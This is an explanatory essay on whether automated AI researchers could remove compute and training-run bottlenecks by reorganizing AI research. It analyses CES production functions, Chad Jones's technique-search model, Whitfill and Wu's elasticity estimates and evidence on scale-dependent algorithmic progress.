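# Whether automated researchers can reorganize AI research to remove its bottleneck steps

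## The steps of AI research and what could hold them up

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. AI systems now do a good deal of it. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. An automated researcher would propose, code, run and interpret AI experiments with little human help.

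Automated researchers would make research labor (thinking, coding and analysis) abundant, but they would not by themselves add computer chips or shorten the time a large model spends in training. Training is an example of a bottleneck step, one that limits the speed of the whole process even when every other step gets faster. Automated researchers might remove bottleneck steps by reorganizing research, which means changing which steps it uses, or their order or size, rather than doing the same steps faster. How fast AI can improve depends greatly on whether they can do this.

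### From an idea to a trained model

Most of this research concerns large language models, which are networks of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train them in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, which researchers call the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article from the AI company Anthropic, describes the loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. In post-training, the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. This stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Both stages depend on hyperparameters,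 the settings that developers choose before a run begins, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is).

All of this takes computing power, or compute, which companies divide among testing ideas (experiment compute), producing the final model (training compute), and running existing models (inference compute). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these as separate inputs alongside labor and data, because a shortage of any one could hold up progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) further divides inference compute into external use by customers and internal use by the company. Automated researchers run on the internal part, so once AI does the thinking, research labor and experiments draw on the same stock of chips.

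Suppose a researcher suspects that a new rule for updating a model's parameters would let the model reach the same loss with 20% less compute. An improvement like this, which gives the same capability for less training compute, is called a compute multiplier. Getting from the suspicion to a better model takes roughly five steps.

Coming up with a research idea takes almost nothing but labor. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and found that high-level planning takes up relatively little of their time, though a project's productivity depends on it. They expected planning to be among the harder parts to automate. Writing the code is also labor and takes far more hours, and all eight expected it to be automated first.

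The next step is proxy runs, which are small training runs that stand in for a large one. The researcher trains one small model with the old rule and another with the new one, then repeats the comparison at several sizes and learning rates, because a good rule with a badly chosen learning rate can look worse than the rule it should replace. Each run takes some experiment compute and some waiting. Labor is needed again at the end, when somebody has to decide whether a small difference in loss is real. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes labor and compute as dependent on each other, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and the chips are of little use without good ideas to test.

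If the rule survives, it goes to larger tests, which catch ideas that help small models but not big ones, and ideas that work alone but clash with other changes. Compute becomes the main constraint at this stage. A near-frontier experiment uses a sizable fraction of a company's computing power. If that fraction is 1%, the company can run at most a hundred such experiments at once, and in practice fewer, because it also needs compute to serve customers.

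The final training run combines the new rule with many other improvements. It takes enormous compute and comparatively little labor, mostly spent watching for crashes and odd behavior. Extra chips cannot entirely remove the wait, because each update to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this serial depth and argues that more compute allows more runs side by side, but shortening a single run takes a technological advance, such as faster chips.

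### A 100-day project

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the gain from speeding up one part of a process depends on how much of the total time that part took. The whole process still takes at least as long as the parts that were not sped up, however fast the other part becomes.

Take an invented project of 100 days, with 50 days of coding, 30 of experiments and 20 of final training, one after another.

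| Case | Coding | Experiments | Final training | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding ten times faster | 5 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 1.8 times |
| Instant coding | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 2 times |
| Coding ten times faster, with shorter experiments and training | 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 4 times |

Making coding, which is half of the work, ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.8, and instant coding would only double its speed. Reaching a factor of 4 requires changes to the other steps. The final run matters most in the long term because if it stays at 20 days, the project can never go more than five times faster, even with instant code and instant experiments.

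In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) argues that three things determine how much AI speeds up any field: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the second row of the table, AI performs half the tasks with a tenfold gain in productivity. The bottleneck is assumed to be as strong as possible, meaning that no saving in coding can substitute for a day of experiments. The dispute over AI research is largely about this last assumption.

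Steps in real projects can also overlap, so a project can take less time than the sum of its steps. For example, an agent can write the code for the next test while the current one runs. The shortest possible duration is then the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. If all the coding can be done while experiments are running, it is not on the critical path, and speeding it up further doesn't shorten the project.

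### Are the slow steps fixed?

One position is that some steps of AI research will remain bottlenecks. Nobody can reliably predict which changes to a machine learning system will help, so researchers have to run experiments, which need chips. Careful planning gets more out of the chips, but only up to a point. Past that point, ideas keep getting harder to find, each new one takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows if the supply of compute stays constant. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes roughly this case before arguing against it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects artificial researchers to speed up research considerably, but it similarly limits its argument to the cognitive part of the work and notes that experiments and data collection remain.

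Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that thousands of copies of similar models will tend to come up with the same solutions, so each extra agent will add less. He thinks the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments will ultimately limit progress.

The opposing view is that the bottlenecks come from how AI research is currently done. Companies built their methods around scarce, expensive researchers, whose limited time makes it sensible to try things and see what works. If thinking were abundant, a quite different method might make sense. Forethought borrows a hypothesis from the growth economist Chad Jones about why machines and workers replace each other more easily over decades than over a year. When many workers arrive, there are too few machines at first, but people then invent ways of producing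 that suit the new balance. Factories and offices take years to adapt this way, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize AI research in days or weeks. The result could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without any more hardware.

The two sides disagree most directly about near-frontier experiments. A skeptic can say that these are the scarce input, whatever happens to the total number of experiments. Forethought replies that, if so, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is a good reply but an incomplete one, because experiments also grew enormously in absolute size over those years. In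 a software intelligence explosion, research labor would multiply while the largest experiments stayed at today's size, and nobody has yet seen how far progress would go under those conditions.

Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software alone could within a year have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 100,000.

### Five ways to reorganize

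Automated researchers could try to avoid these limits by replacing large runs with small ones, predicting results instead of running experiments, running steps in parallel, making each run more efficient, or choosing directions that need less compute. Each approach aims to shorten a different part of the 100 days, and each can fail for different reasons.

Small runs can replace large ones if results carry over from one size to the next. The two main tools for this are scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error, or loss, from its size, data or training compute, so a handful of small runs can forecast a big one. Hyperparameter transfer means tuning settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reusing them on a large one. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but Lambert cautions that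 people don't always find a model with lower loss more useful. An improvement found in small runs may also fade as models grow, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Whitfill and Wu's (2025) answer to the question in their title, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, depends largely on whether results from small runs carry over.

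Automated researchers could go further and predict an experiment's result instead of running it. Experienced researchers already do this when they drop an idea as hopeless, and an automated researcher with better judgment could drop more of them. Forethought describes a deliberately absurd extreme case in which an unlimited number of AI systems simulate an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This is impossible in practice, but it shows that thought could replace compute in principle. A more practical concern is that predictions are most likely to be wrong for the unfamiliar ideas that might matter most, and checking those predictions requires real runs.

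Running steps in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute used. A company with enough free chips can finish the 30 days of experiments in five days if they consist of six separate five-day runs, but not if each result determines what to try next. Trammell says coordination is another limit, because a million AI researchers help only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. He thinks machines may do this far better than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. He claims that some limit exists at any given moment, and that raising it is itself a research problem.

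Runs need less chip time when the code is faster, the chips are better used, hopeless experiments are stopped early, or the algorithms are more efficient. Forethought emphasizes algorithmic efficiency. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability with the same chips. But this shortens the 30 days only if the experiments stay at their old capability level. A company that uses the saved compute to test stronger models can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Similarly, the final run falls from 20 days to 10 only if the company doesn't make the model bigger.

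Finally, researchers could turn to directions that need little compute, such as better training data or scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies it with tools and memory. Forethought proposes that there may be several routes to much stronger AI, of which only one has to work, whereas economists' production functions, formulas that relate inputs to output, often treat research as a chain with a weakest link. Lambert doubts that agents will find the routes that matter. He expects them to excel at improving a measure they can see, but worries that this will not produce the new paradigms that further progress needs.

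### Evidence that could settle it

Evidence of rapid automation alone will not decide between the two positions. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society discussed the automation of AI research. Participants kept talking past one another. Someone who expects slow progress can see the automation of coding as rapid progress toward the next bottleneck, and someone who expects fast progress can see a step that resists automation as a flaw in the tools that will soon be fixed. Evidence about particular steps, and whether anything can replace them, is more informative.

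Some of the evidence is statistical, such as Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily labor has replaced compute, which used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The history of the field shows how much compute past discoveries needed, which helps in judging research directions that need little compute. Researchers can test two of the routes fairly directly by checking whether methods that do best in small runs also do best in large ones, and whether people or models can predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. The structure of experiments and the records of large training runs show which waiting is unavoidable and which comes from crashes, queues and poor planning. Measurements of automated engineering show how much the cost of a run can fall.

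Trials that give AI agents a research problem and a fixed budget come closest to testing reorganization directly, since an agent short of compute has a strong reason to find ways to need less of it. Observations from inside companies cover real work at full scale, though outsiders see only part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with most of its most informative evidence redacted. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it found that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the research AI performs and how compute is used. Interviews and forecasts are weaker evidence than any of these, but they are the only kind that can cover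 a research process with practically unlimited labor, because no such process exists yet.

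## Economic models of research labor and compute

Economists have long studied what happens when one input grows and another does not. The debate about AI research has mostly used one of their production functions, the CES function (for constant elasticity of substitution), which they usually apply to workers and machines:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, L is research labor, K is compute, and Y is the pace at which AI software improves. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labor. The parameter ρ controls how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When the elasticity is below 1 (ρ < 0), the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can do. When the elasticity is 1 (ρ = 0), the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y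 = K^α × L^(1−α), in which more labor always brings more output.

### A ceiling on speed

If both inputs equal 1 today, today's pace is also 1. If compute then stays fixed while labor grows, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero (at ρ = −1, it is 1/L). Labor's term shrinks with it, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5, this limit is 2^(1/|ρ|), and the pace of research cannot exceed it however many researchers there are.

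| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

Small changes in ρ greatly change the ceiling on the speedup but have little effect on early gains. With ten times the labor, research goes 2.4 times as fast if the ceiling is about 6, and 3.2 times as fast if there is no ceiling. A company in the early stages of automation would therefore have trouble telling from its pace of progress whether it faced such a ceiling.

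The ceiling also depends on α. At today's inputs, 1% more compute speeds up research by α%. If ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is a 20-fold speedup when α is 0.3 but only a 2.4-fold speedup when α is 0.7. A company that mainly lacks good researchers therefore has much more to gain from automated ones than a company that mainly lacks chips.

### Epoch AI's objection and the replies to it

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued that such a ceiling would stop a software intelligence explosion. Research needs both thinking and data from experiments. Of the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three to four times a year, which suggests that experiments matter. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity in AI research, so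 it looked at other industries. One study of US manufacturing put the elasticity between labor and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that even this value would make an explosion end before software efficiency had improved tenfold. It also acknowledged that the evidence was poor and that AI research might be an exception, with an elasticity of 1 or more.

An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Forethought used these figures to reconstruct the argument but could not tell where the tenfold limit came from. A ceiling on speed doesn't by itself limit the total improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects published estimates of algorithmic progress, including 3 and 10 times a year. At 3 times a year, a 100,000-fold improvement takes ten and a half years, so achieving it in one year would require progress more than 10 times faster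 than today's. At 10 times a year, it takes five years, so a ceiling of 6 would just allow it in one year. A fizzle within a factor of ten also requires that ideas quickly become harder to find.

Two of Forethought's seven replies to the objection concern the quality of the borrowed elasticity estimate. Elasticities are hard to estimate in any industry. The studies also typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Economists chose the CES formula largely because it is convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. These are good reasons to distrust the estimate, but they don't show that it is too low, because the bottleneck could just as well be tighter outside the observed range.

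Another reply is that the implied ceilings are implausibly low. Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between 2 and 100. Forethought talked to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, such as running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping them early. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. After these conversations, Forethought considered a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. But this is a judgment rather than a measurement, and Forethought concedes that a skeptic can simply accept a low ceiling.

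Manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best. The median guess was six times. If ρ = −0.4, that is also the maximum speedup from an unlimited number of researchers of any quality. Either the guess or the maximum is therefore probably wrong, but eight guesses are too few to tell which.

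The survey points to an effect that the simple formula omits. A better researcher may choose better experiments and so get more from each chip. We can represent this by replacing K with bK, where b is the useful evidence that a unit of compute yields. The ceiling then becomes b × α^(1/ρ), so doubling b doubles the ceiling, which no improvement in labor alone can do.

Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. This also concerns b, but such algorithms raise b only if experiments well below near-frontier size are informative enough.

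Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that limited compute would then make little difference until labor had grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to understate the constraint, because in the table, with only 1,000 times the labor, the pace at ρ = −0.2 is already just a third of the pace at ρ = 0.

### Why substitution might become easier

The two remaining replies, about new methods and about alternative routes, are the ones that concern reorganization. The idea that new methods loosen bottlenecks comes from Chad Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*. (Benjamin Jones, who wrote about the share of research tasks that AI performs, is a different economist.)

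Chad Jones proposed that an economy's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is low in the short run, because each method of production suits a particular mix of inputs, and 1 in the long run, once people have found methods that suit a new mix. He wanted to reconcile most studies, which find an elasticity below 1, with the growth record of the United States. Income per person there had grown at a steady rate for 125 years while equipment such as computers kept getting cheaper relative to other goods, and in standard growth theory those two facts fit together only if the elasticity is exactly 1.

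A year later Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, built a fuller model of this. Each production technique has two numbers, a for output per worker and b for output per unit of capital. With L workers and K units of capital, a technique produces aL or bK, whichever is smaller. Once its machines are fully used, more workers add nothing, so within a technique one input can't substitute for the other. Researchers discover techniques at random, and producers use whichever gives the most output from the workers and machines they have.

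The result depends on how common very good techniques are. Jones assumes that a and b follow independent Pareto distributions, in which extreme values are rare but keep turning up. The chance that a random technique produces more than some amount y is then proportional to K^q × L^p × y^−(p+q), where p and q describe how quickly high values of a and b become rare. After N tries at finding a technique, the expected output of the best one is proportional to

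(N × K^q × L^p)^(1/(p+q))

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1. A collection of techniques can therefore have no hard bottleneck even though each technique in it has one.

Jones checked by simulation that the result doesn't require completely rigid techniques. He gave each technique an elasticity of 0.5, drew about 500 at a time, and recorded the best output at 1,000 ratios of capital to labor. On logarithmic axes, the points fell around a straight line with a slope of 0.325, close to the one-third the formula predicts. With the same settings, 1,000 times as much labor on the same capital would raise output about a hundredfold. A single technique with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on capital and labor could at most double it.

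### Would this work for AI research?

In one respect, AI research looks easier to reorganize quickly than manufacturing, because chips are much more flexible than factory machines. In some of the models that Jones discusses, manufacturing adjusts slowly because a factory machine needs a fixed number of workers once it is built, so the ratio of workers to machines changes only as new machines replace old ones. A company can use the same chips for one large experiment today and a thousand small ones tomorrow, and automated researchers could rewrite the software and procedures quickly. This supports Forethought's suggestion that reorganization might take days or weeks.

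In the 2004 model, however, substitution gets easier as people find more techniques, not as time passes. Any finite collection of techniques still caps output at K times the highest b in the collection. To do a hundred times as much research on the same chips, automated researchers would need a method that gets a hundred times as much out of each chip, and thinking faster would help only if it led them to such a method.

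The search for ways around the bottleneck could itself run into the bottleneck. In the 2004 model, research effort grows over time, and trying out a technique uses none of the scarce capital. In AI research, anyone who proposes a substitute for a large experiment that uses less compute has to check that it gives the right answer, and the obvious way to do that is to run some large experiments. Past results would help, since a company can test a new method against experiments it has already run, but they would help least with ideas unlike anything tried before. I think this is the main gap in the analogy between the model and AI research, and closing it would take empirical evidence.

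The economic evidence behind the analogy is also weaker than it first appears. Jones largely infers the long-run elasticity of 1 from steady growth. He notes that direct estimates close to 1 typically come from studies that ignore technological change, an omission that pushes the estimates toward 1. In the history he describes, equipment became more plentiful relative to output, gradually and over many decades. Automated research would instead suddenly add a large amount of labor to a fixed stock of chips, which is unprecedented.

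The result depends on the Pareto assumption, which Jones illustrates by comparing heights with incomes. As the record height rises, the chance that the next record exceeds it by more than 5% shrinks, because nobody is ten feet tall. For incomes, that chance stays about the same. Data on patents and scientific output fit the income pattern fairly well, though that pattern is often hard to distinguish from one in which extreme values are rarer. Ways of saving compute could resemble heights if finding out whether an idea works takes some minimum amount of training. The result also assumes that a and b are independent. If they are not, the long-run elasticity need not be 1.

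*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces on inventors. High prices encourage inventions that make better use of scarce inputs, while a large market encourages inventions that use abundant ones. The first force is stronger when inputs are hard to substitute for each other. In that case, a company with plenty of AI labor and too few chips would have a strong incentive to look for methods that save compute, though it might not find any.

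Forethought describes an extreme case in which AI systems do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, which seems to make the search unnecessary. The case is correct about the formula, since a negative ρ can't hold in the limit if labor can replace any experiment. But it has almost no practical importance, because the AI researchers run on chips too. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations to write one token (a word or piece of a word). If it needed ten tokens to work out a single multiplication, it would use about two trillion operations to do what a chip does in one, so running the experiment would take far less compute.

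Thought could usefully replace compute only through shortcuts, such as a theory that predicts the result without reproducing the calculation. The example also shows that a fixed stock of chips limits how much labor can grow. Labor grows only as AI systems need less compute to run, or as they take chips away from experiments.

### Weakest and strongest links

With a negative ρ, the CES function is a weakest-link model, in which progress stalls if either input does. Chad Jones, whose earlier work is the source of the hopeful hypothesis, has recently emphasized weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a model of the US economy in which weak links restrain growth from AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects large gains only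 after automation has removed the vast majority of such weak links.

How long that delay lasts depends on how quickly automation spreads. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other fields lead to a singularity within six years. However, their model lets a growing economy pay for more research, so its results apply less to a company limited to the chips it already owns.

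Forethought's idea that only one of several routes has to work amounts to a strongest-link model. Each route, whether it relies on small experiments, better experimental design, new training data or scaffolding, would have its own ρ, and researchers would choose the route with the most favorable value. Jones models the same kind of choice among techniques.

The two kinds of model are compatible, since each route is a chain of steps. A strongest-link argument works if at least one chain has no step that requires a lot of scarce compute, but not if every chain shares such a step. For example, small experiments, better designs and new data might all produce improvements that are useless until a company combines them in a large training run. Having three routes to that run wouldn't make it any shorter. Scaffolding avoids the run because it improves what an existing model can do, but nobody has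 shown that scaffolding alone would produce enough improvement.

### Experiment compute in two recent models

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the effect of experiment compute depends on how strongly it complements AI capabilities. If the two are strong complements, each improvement in AI speeds up research less than the one before. The paper does not choose a value for the elasticity of substitution between them, and it describes the best direct attempt to estimate one, by Whitfill and Wu, as inconclusive.

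The paper examines whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more outside inputs such as chips or people. It measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For progress to accelerate this way, the paper calculates, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough estimate from reported productivity gains is 9%, and probably rising. But the calculation uses data from years when compute for experiments was roughly tripling annually. With chips fixed, a figure above 15% could fall again as experiments became scarce, so crossing the threshold would show that acceleration had begun but not how far it could go.

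An appendix to the same paper gets closer to reorganization. Economists usually assume that capability equals algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T, so that better algorithms always help. The appendix considers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so if compute stops growing, capability cannot rise above T². Research on past progress suggests that AI development partly works this way, because many of the largest gains came from algorithms that work best at large scale.

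The appendix also gives a more hopeful reading of the same history. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more compute every year and looked for ways to use it. With a fixed supply, they would look for algorithms that make the most of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. On this view, rapid self-improvement on fixed compute is still possible, but researchers would have to change what they look for. Past data can't show how well that would work, because no leading company has had to do it for long.

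The other model, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), counts the compute used to run automated researchers but leaves out the compute used for experiments. In this model, an explosion requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough and to become cheaper to run quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from published ranges, and the cost of running AI was usually the tighter limit. Tadepalli acknowledges the omission and says that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

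Adding experiments to the model could completely change the answer. If research needs a fixed amount of experiment compute that labor can't readily replace, its pace has a ceiling. Ideas also get harder to find in this model, so growth would eventually slow, and no simulation would meet Tadepalli's definition of an explosion. If better algorithms also allow equally informative experiments to run with less compute, the ceiling rises as the algorithms improve, and an explosion is possible again.

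Tadepalli's model can also be used to estimate how much reorganization could help. In the model, people are the scarce input, and tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, halving the share that needs people raises the ceiling about sixfold. The algebra is the same if experiment compute is the scarce input. If automated researchers found a way to do half of the compute-heavy tasks by thinking instead, they would raise the ceiling by about the same factor, with no extra chips and the same elasticity. The model doesn't show whether they could do this.

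The limit on how much extra labor alone can speed up research has to be measured, and the obvious measurements may be too coarse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving research teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In the CES formula with equal weights, doubling labor alone speeds up research by 33% if extra labor can at most double the pace, and by 41% if there is no limit. Managers could not reliably tell those apart. Cutting compute to a hundredth while keeping labor the same would distinguish the two cases much better, because the pace would fall to 2% of its original level in the first and 10% in the second.

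## Statistical estimates from past AI progress

Economists have had to infer the elasticity from choices that companies made for other reasons, because nobody has tested it directly by cutting a leading company's experiment compute by 99%. Whitfill and Wu did this for AI research, where compute has become much cheaper relative to wages. The more easily a company can replace people with compute, the more it should increase its compute per person in response.

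### Hiring and compute at four companies

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rate of the chips each company probably had that year. Research compute was the hardest to measure. They took public estimates of each company's training compute and assumed that research compute was always a third as large, a ratio the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

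In the first version of their model, the inputs to research are compute and labor. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible then follows this equation:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff was 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes.

In the second version, the number of near-frontier experiments takes the place of compute:

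E = x × K/T

T is the company's training compute, and x describes how well small experiments stand in for large ones. If a run at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

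The same records can be used to support both answers. Suppose a company's wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, its staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and training compute both grow 1,000-fold.

| Input | Change in price | Change in amount per employee | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10 times cheaper | 100 times more | 2 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 100 times more expensive | 10 times fewer | 0.5 |

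The company looks very flexible if research is measured in compute, because it used 100 times more compute per employee when the price fell tenfold. But a near-frontier experiment now uses 1,000 times more compute, which is only ten times cheaper, so each experiment costs 100 times more. The company ran only ten times fewer experiments per employee in response, which suggests it could not easily do without them. How flexible it appears therefore depends on whether a unit of research is defined as a fixed amount of compute or a fixed fraction of the largest model.

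The standard errors are 0.34 for the first estimate and 0.18 for the second, or 0.66 and 0.42 after allowing for guesswork in the data. With the larger errors, the 95% interval for the first estimate runs from about 1.3 to 3.9, and the interval for the second has an upper end of about 0.7. Even the larger errors may be too small, since standard methods for calculating them are unreliable with only four companies.

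Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis for DeepMind alone, without 2024, and from 2020 onward, and the two versions still gave conflicting results. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first elasticity fell from above 1 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but with equal weights on labor and compute, an elasticity of 0.89 would cap the pace of research at roughly 300 times today's.

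They also argue that if the first version were right, adding training compute to its equation should leave the elasticity unchanged, but it changes enormously. However, they set research compute at a third of training compute, so the added variable is already part of the left side of the equation. The elasticity would therefore probably have changed even if the first version were right.

The same assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments at each company constant for the whole period. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would have little effect. The ratio is also disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

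The most important quantity for reorganization may be x, which Whitfill and Wu treat as fixed. If the elasticity is near zero, the number of experiments determines the pace of research, and making small runs ten times as informative would help as much as having ten times the chips. Extra labor alone would then produce no progress, but labor that finds better ways to use small runs still could.

### Fewer large experiments, steady progress

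Forethought argues that near-frontier experiments can't be a tight bottleneck, because they became scarcer while algorithms kept improving. Recent growth rates support the claim that they became scarcer. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the compute used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3 times a year. At those rates, the number of experiments the world could run that each use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run falls by about a quarter each year, and by almost 80% in five years.

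But other inputs grew over the same years. Staff at the leading companies roughly doubled or tripled each year. If these extra people made up for the missing large experiments, automated researchers might do the same. But the extra chips may have made up for those experiments instead, by allowing many more medium-sized ones, and that would not help a company with a fixed stock of chips. The historical record fits both explanations.

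The world's total is also the wrong measure for a particular company. A leading company whose share of the world's chips was rising could have run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Whitfill and Wu assume the number of these experiments stayed constant, so their data can't confirm that they became scarcer where most of the progress happened.

The second half of the argument is that algorithms kept improving. Researchers usually measure this improvement by comparing models of increasing size, so some of the apparent progress may come from the increase in size.

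### Improvements that grow with scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language model pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

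Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times more efficient at this small scale, even including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Thousands of agents that each find a small improvement might likewise achieve much less in total than their separate results suggest.

To look for the missing progress, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The reducible part of the loss fell as compute^−0.093 for transformers and compute^−0.067 for LSTMs, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. They estimate that, at the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023, the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute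 between larger models and more text, reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes by a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is a factor of about 3,360. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits depend on size, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The total depends heavily on the gap between the two exponents. It would be 485 if the gap were a quarter smaller and 35,860 if it were a quarter larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The finding that gains depend on scale is more robust than the total, because the two changes still accounted for most of the progress under every exponent gap tested. Gundlach and colleagues may even undercount the scale-dependent gains. They treat the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each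 token, as a constant factor of two, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which it also gains more at larger scale.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering improvements as well as from using them, because a change that looks minor or even harmful in small runs may be very valuable in large ones. Their two main examples differ in whether small runs reveal the improvement's value. The transformer was already about eight times more efficient than the LSTM in very small runs, and the gap visibly grew within the range of sizes tested. Their final experiments took three days on eight fairly old chips. An automated researcher that tried every idea at several small sizes could have found this improvement with little compute, although Gundlach and colleagues already knew how to tune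 a transformer.

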